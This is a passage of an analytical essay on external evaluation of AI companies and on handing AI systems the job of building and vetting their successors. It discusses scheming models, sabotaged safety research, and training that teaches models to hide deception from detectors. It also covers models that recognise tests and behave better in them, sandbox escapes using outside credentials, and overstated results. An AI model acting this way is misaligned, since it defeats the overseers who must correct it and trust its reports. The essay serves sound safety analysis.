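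The terms of access differ. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes METR's position at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe each group's arrangement with OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms.

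| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Six people for four months, with access to selected models, data and staff | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in set categories, and decides what falls in each | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
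| Other limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto | Statements by staff need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results on models that only OpenAI uses |

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from an exercise with four companies, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

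METR, Apollo and Transluce may all tell readers when redactions matter. But a redaction doesn't necessarily mean bad news. Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid helping other AI developers, which is a reason to hide harmless evidence too. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of the evidence is alarming, and a company redacts 80% of the alarming evidence and 60% of the rest. Learning that a piece of evidence was redacted then raises the chance that it is alarming from 20% to only 25%.

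As in Tirole's model, access to staff matters because employees may know what the company would prefer to hide. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would discourage an employee who feared the company's reaction. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

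Apollo has since reported that OpenAI narrowed its pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo may be unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions.

### Who vouches for the auditor?

Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have also promised external audits under a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its message to the companies as "police yourselves". Anthropic says the pledge is to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, so embedded evaluators may satisfy it. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its own embedded assessments as fulfilling the accord. Anthropic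 and OpenAI each chose their own evaluators.

So far the companies and the evaluators themselves do most of the vouching. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who work at OpenAI, although Transluce takes no payment from it. Transluce's full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which OpenAI describes as independent. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

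METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee, but those examiners answer to a public authority that can order a bank to change, while METR can mainly publish. An evaluator that wants to be invited back also has a reason to be lenient, even without a bribe.

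Alchian and Demsetz's remedy is hard to apply here. An evaluator with shares in an AI company would gain from the company's growth as well as lose from its failures, and Anthropic rightly says that evaluators shouldn't hold any. Legal liability for missed dangers would be closer to their idea, but no audit firm could pay for a catastrophe. Fees create a problem too. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators.

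Evaluators could also check each other's work, as in Hurwicz's circle. METR already has access at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a second group could repeat part of its analysis with the same unredacted evidence. But if all the groups depend on the same few companies for access, each may expect the others to stay quiet.

Planted violations look more practical, because a developer can give a model a known flaw and see whether evaluators find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not see its internals or training data, did not. To test evaluators who work for the public, someone other than the company would have to choose the flaw and keep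 it secret. A government could do that even if it couldn't evaluate the company's models itself.

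## Should people let AI systems vet their own successors?

The assessors in the last section are people, but AI systems do a growing share of the work on the models those people assess. Anthropic estimates, based on ratings by Claude models, that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. By September, Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code contributions, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

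AI systems still do some of this work badly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results and would have misled anyone who relied on them. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method.

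### Three kinds of handoff

Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025) gives the example of a company whose AI agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day. Reading each one for a minute would take 167 hours a day, so people could no longer keep up. A person might still have to approve every new model, but couldn't tell whether the agents had faked the safety results. Clymer says the company has then "passed the buck" to AI, whatever its official procedures are.

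He describes three jobs that a company could give to a first system, M₁:

- **One-time handoff.** M₁ does all the remaining work of creating safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
- **Iterated handoff.** M₁ builds and vets a more capable system, M₂, which takes over and may do the same for M₃.
- **Advice on trust.** M₁ investigates whether people should trust M₁ itself with either of the other jobs.

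A dishonest M₁ would recommend itself for the job. Clymer would combine the three approaches and wants human researchers to understand the work well enough to know what a good adviser should consider. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives a similar two-step plan as a reason for optimism. People would first build AI replacements for the most trustworthy and competent people alive, then direct those AIs to solve the remaining problems.

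Clymer compares a handoff with continued human oversight, not with perfect safety. Human overseers can leak secrets, help a misbehaving system or make mistakes. He argues that a handoff is safer if M₁ is more capable and more trustworthy than the people it replaces. A company could test M₁'s capability by removing recent AI research from its training data and seeing whether it can rediscover the results.

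Trustworthiness is harder to establish. Clymer calls a system trustworthy if it behaves the same in tests as on the job in every way that matters for safety. He offers four arguments that a company could combine.

| Argument for trusting M₁ | What has to be true | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| It behaves well and will continue to | It isn't faking, and its copies don't all go wrong in the same way | The job may involve years' worth of work that no test resembles |
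| AI agents keep each other in check | Several agents would have to misbehave at about the same time to do harm | Similar agents may predict each other, and more capable ones may escape the checks |
| More supervised research would not change the decision | AI systems have already done years' worth of research on the question without sabotaging it | People can read only a small part of that research |
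| The agents have good reasons to behave | They value the rewards on offer and don't share each other's goals | They may not believe the promises, or may prefer to collude |

For the second argument, Clymer points to dictators such as Nicolae Ceaușescu. Most of Ceaușescu's own officials hated him, but he ruled Romania for years because his opponents couldn't coordinate. Clymer regards this kind of control as a backup.

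The third argument would let people decide on a handoff without reading all the research behind it. But if the record of that research has a million entries and a saboteur has altered ten, people who read 500 at random have about a 0.5% chance of seeing an altered one. Clymer therefore wants monitors to direct people to suspicious entries, and testers to plant sabotage to see whether the monitors notice it. Monitors may still miss an omission, such as a promising idea that the AI systems never tried.

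### Losing control but keeping trust

In the comments under Clymer's post, Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good alignment research from bad could train an AI to produce good research. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) He imagined a foundation that trains an AI entirely on its own publications and its own judges' ratings. If the judges always reward reassuring essays, the AI learns to reassure them even when they are badly wrong. Developers who can check whether a problem has been solved can often train a model to solve it, but if the check has flaws, the model learns to exploit them.

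Clymer agreed that a model trained to tell people what they want to hear would be useless here. He proposed instead training a model to imitate how good researchers change their minds as they learn more, and then giving it far more time than any person has. His example starts with a model that imitates three months of Yudkowsky's work. Copies of it would build and check a model that imitates six months of work. That model would help build one that imitates a year, and so on. Twelve doublings would give a model that imitates 1,024 years of work.

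Each new model would face tasks only slightly different from those in its tests. Clymer thinks a sudden change for the worse would therefore be unlikely unless the model had been faking all along. People would mainly have to make sure the early models aren't faking.

Yudkowsky did not think anyone could train a model to imitate him without it becoming dangerous, because a mind at that level would start to reflect on itself. Clymer said he would not be surprised if that happened by default, and that preventing it was most of the work people still have to do. Yudkowsky compared the plan to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140, until the first group is supposedly in charge of a government. Clymer accepted the description if "controlling" was changed to "creating".

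Clymer uses "control" to mean limiting a system's options so that it can't act unsafely. The three-month model can control the six-month model during short tasks, but has to trust it to build the next model. The last model in the chain could therefore do great harm without anyone being able to stop it. Clymer claims that people could still be right to trust it, because each model was trustworthy and made sure that its successor was too.

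If people let AI systems vet their own successors, the chain adds a great deal of capability without adding any control. It also has only 12 links. If each link has a 1% chance of going wrong and later models never recover, the chance that none goes wrong is 89%. At 5% per link, it is 54%.

Clymer's answer to the IQ comparison doesn't settle Yudkowsky's original question. People with poor judgement about alignment may also misjudge whether a model changes its mind for good reasons. They would then start the chain with a bad first link and have no way to tell. Clymer suggested that the disagreement might depend on whether training a model to imitate how people improve their views would work as well as giving people more time.

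He also said that the imitations of Yudkowsky were only an illustration. He expected companies to train their models mostly on automatically generated tasks with checkable answers, and then on tasks that are hard to check. A critic asked why success on the checkable tasks should carry over to the others. Judging whether the next AI system is safe is one of the tasks that are hard to check.

Another commenter gave the example of a kind, well-behaved musician who takes charge of the economy and makes disastrous decisions. The musician wasn't faking kindness, but had never needed the skills the new job requires. Clymer replied that AI agents would follow instructions and wouldn't have to settle new moral questions when the stakes were high. The commenter answered that a system that follows instructions still makes decisions, and that these systems would make nearly all the decisions about their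 successors. This seems right, because a system told to build a safe successor has to judge what counts as safe.

### What to do with a warning

Suppose developers find a model planning to behave well until it gets to build its successor. Another participant in the exchange asked what the developers should do next, and said every plan seemed to fail at this point. If they train the model until their detector stops finding such plans, they may only have taught it to hide them.

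Clymer suggested training with one detector and using a different one to check whether the deception was gone. The critic replied that developers would mostly be unable to tell whether they had made progress or just removed the warning sign.

A third participant proposed using the detector only to accept or reject models, never to train them. The developers would discard a model that failed and train a new one by a different method. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of training runs produce an honest model, and that the detector passes 90% of honest models and 30% of deceptive ones. A model that passes then has a 43% chance of being honest (0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.24)). If training on the detector's output instead made deceptive models pass as often as honest ones, without making any of them honest, a pass would not be evidence of honesty and the probability would stay at 20%.

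This helps much less if honest models are rare. If only 1% of runs produce one, passing raises the probability that a model is honest to about 3%. Another commenter objected that repeatedly choosing training methods by their detector results is still a slow way of training against the detector. The fictional company in *AI 2027* had this problem when it searched for a method that produced reassuring reasoning. Developers could avoid this by picking methods at random, but they might have to pay for many training runs.

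Refusing to train on warnings also has a drawback, because it leaves the developers with a model they know to be bad. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* weighs the chance that training makes a model more honest in general against the chance that it favours deception the monitor can't see. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (CoT is chain of thought, a model's written reasoning) is more hopeful. It argues that training on imperfect signs of good behaviour can help produce good behaviour, and cites the fairly good conduct of current models as possible evidence. However, people have observed that conduct mainly on tasks they can check.

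### When a model suspects a test

Under Clymer's definition, a trustworthy model must behave in tests as it will on the job. A model that recognises tests could pass them all and still behave differently on the job. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

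A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently because of it. In the worst case, though, the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, so only the cases where it suspects nothing, about 40 out of 1,000, would show how it behaves the rest of the time. If it misbehaved in 2% of cases where it suspected nothing, there would be a 45% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in those 40.

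It is harder to tell whether one model is an improvement on the last if the new one behaves differently when it suspects a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the new model as low. But it also said that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model being more cautious when it suspects a test.

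A weaker AI overseer would have the same difficulty testing a stronger successor, and the successor might also understand the tests better than the overseer does.

### A basin of good deference

Clymer compared a chain of AI systems to a ball in a bowl. A small change at each step may push the ball up the side, but it rolls back if the systems notice and repair the damage. He said he didn't know whether the comparison holds in practice.

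Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny develop a similar idea in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). They say that an AI system is in the "basin of good deference" if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to build successors that are better in all these respects, without causing a catastrophe itself. The first system doesn't have to be perfect, but the requirements are still demanding:

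- It must not be secretly planning to gain power.
- It must try hard to do good work even when nobody can check the result, as in research on confusing questions with no test for the right answer.
- It needs good judgement about strategy, including when to make AI more capable and when to work on safety instead.
- It must accept correction from some group of people, and leave them long-term decisions such as how to govern the Earth.

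They would prefer a first system that is roughly as capable as the best human experts and no more. People can oversee such a system more easily than a superhuman one, and it is less likely to be scheming. It might still work more than 30 times as fast as a person, so each copy could do two and a half years of human work in a month.

Later systems might be better than the first because improving them would be part of the first system's job. It could spend years studying how to align and test its successor, and ask people for help where its own judgement was weak. It could also gain time by coordinating with rival developers or giving them its safety methods, which would make their systems less dangerous.

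Greenblatt and Stastny call the extra effort a tax and measure it as a percentage of the effort needed to make the systems more capable. If the next generation takes ten months of capability work, a 10% tax adds one month and a 1,000% tax, which they consider possible, adds a hundred. They expect the tax to become small eventually, but a company with close rivals might not have time for the extra work.

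They estimate a chance of over 90% that the AI systems would manage the risks successfully, given a good start and a small or moderate lead over outside dangers, such as one month. They put a question mark after the figure. The estimate leaves out much of the danger, because they mostly assume that somebody else has already made sure the first system isn't scheming. Suppose there is a 70% chance that it isn't scheming, and a 60% chance that a system which isn't scheming is also good enough in other ways. With these two invented figures, the overall chance of success is about 38% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9).

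Greenblatt and Stastny are confident that something like the basin exists, but say it is unclear how it works and how easily developers could get into it. They worry more that it may be very hard to reach than that it doesn't exist. AI systems inside it might not know how much effort to spend on safety, because the qualities that matter are hard to measure. People also wouldn't know how much lead time to leave them.

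The edge of the basin is the most important unknown. Suppose each system's level of flaws is ten times the square of its predecessor's. This rule is invented, but it behaves as a basin should:

| Generation | Starts at 5% | Starts at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 12% |
| Second | 2.5% | 14.4% |
| Third | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Fourth | 0.04% | 43% |

Each system improves on the last below a threshold of 10%, and is worse than the last above it. In the chains with fading foundations, the starting point stopped mattering after enough links. Here it determines whether the systems get better or worse, so people would have to start the first system below a threshold that nobody has located.

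The systems also need a correct idea of what counts as an improvement. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of wisdom would reliably move its successors closer to that idea, and every check it ran would show progress. Checks by different systems could help if those systems made different mistakes. Clymer warned that if all the systems were copies, a single bad idea could spread through them, with no human overseer left to notice it.

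Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decisions. A company hands off trust when it relies on AI systems that it can't check or restrain. It hands off decisions when the systems also choose what to do. A government could hand off trust without handing off decisions by letting AI systems design and test a successor but deciding for itself whether to use it. It would still have to trust the systems, because its decision would depend on test results it couldn't verify. But it could also act on other evidence, such as a warning from a rival company, or refuse a successor it didn't want even if that successor was safe.

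Greenblatt and Stastny want people to keep making the longer-term decisions while AI systems take over most of the others. They write that a rushed handoff poses huge risks and that more time for safety work would be much better, but that it is probably the best available strategy if nobody can get more time. That is a reasonable case for preparing a handoff, but not for starting one while developers still can't tell whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test.

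### Could a tower of supervisors give a guarantee?

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no chain of AI supervisors can certify that an AI system will stay safe. The argument starts from Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

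For safety, the proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a program S could tell whether any given program is safe.
2. Take any program X, and write a new program Y that first simulates X and then, if the simulation ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. If X runs forever, Y never does any harm and is safe. If X finishes, Y is unsafe.
4. So S's verdict on Y would reveal whether X ever finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this question for every X, so S cannot exist.

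Gumbau Mezquita applies the theorem to systems that modify themselves. If a rule for self-modification turns some safe programs into unsafe ones, and meets some further conditions, no program can decide for every system whether its next modification will change its safety status. He argues that adding a supervisor doesn't help. A supervisor that sees only part of a system's behaviour can miss harm in the part it doesn't see. One that can assess all of it must itself be a general AI, so its own reliability is just as uncertain. Every additional supervisor has the same problem.

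The theorems are correct, but they don't support this conclusion about every chain. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but a particular program can still have a proof of safety. For example, a program that prints the square of any whole number will never print a negative number, and one line of algebra proves this for every input without running the program. Likewise, someone may be able to certify a specific supervisor even though no general test for supervisors exists.

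Developers can avoid assessing every possible successor by accepting only those that come with a proof, as Milawa's users do with new checkers, and rejecting the rest, even if some are safe. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a version of this method, called proof-carrying code, in which an AI must attach a proof of safety before it acts. He points out that the AI then can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long. He also accepts that people can in principle check one fixed, finite system completely, though this could take an impossibly long time. His theorem, he adds, may not apply if a system can make only a few permitted kinds of change.

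These exceptions cover much of what a careful developer would want. The developer can block any modification that lacks a valid proof, without having to predict whether every future modification will be safe. If the same trusted checker examines every generation, no AI system has to certify its successor. But the Löbian obstacle applies again if each system has to prove that its successor's proofs are reliable.

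In the argument, an adequate supervisor also counts as a general AI because it must be able to run any computation. Ordinary programming languages meet that condition without being intelligent. Moreover, the verifiers in interactive proofs can check claims by provers far stronger than themselves.

Gumbau Mezquita's result about testing is more relevant to how companies assess models today. For any finite set of tests, there is a program that passes them all and fails on some other input. If the testers add more cases after each modification, the program can change so that it passes those too and still fails on inputs just outside them. He gives a sequence of programs in which every version passes all its tests and is unsafe. An ordinary program would be unlikely to follow this pattern by accident, but a model that could recognise its tests and had the goal of passing them might do so deliberately.

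A proof would avoid that problem, but somebody first has to write down exactly what it should prove. Developers can do this for a property such as "this program never opens files outside its folder". Nobody has defined acting safely among people that precisely, and developers don't train today's neural networks to be easy to reason about. A successor designed for proof might have to be much simpler, or have a small part whose behavior can be proven and that limits what the rest can do.
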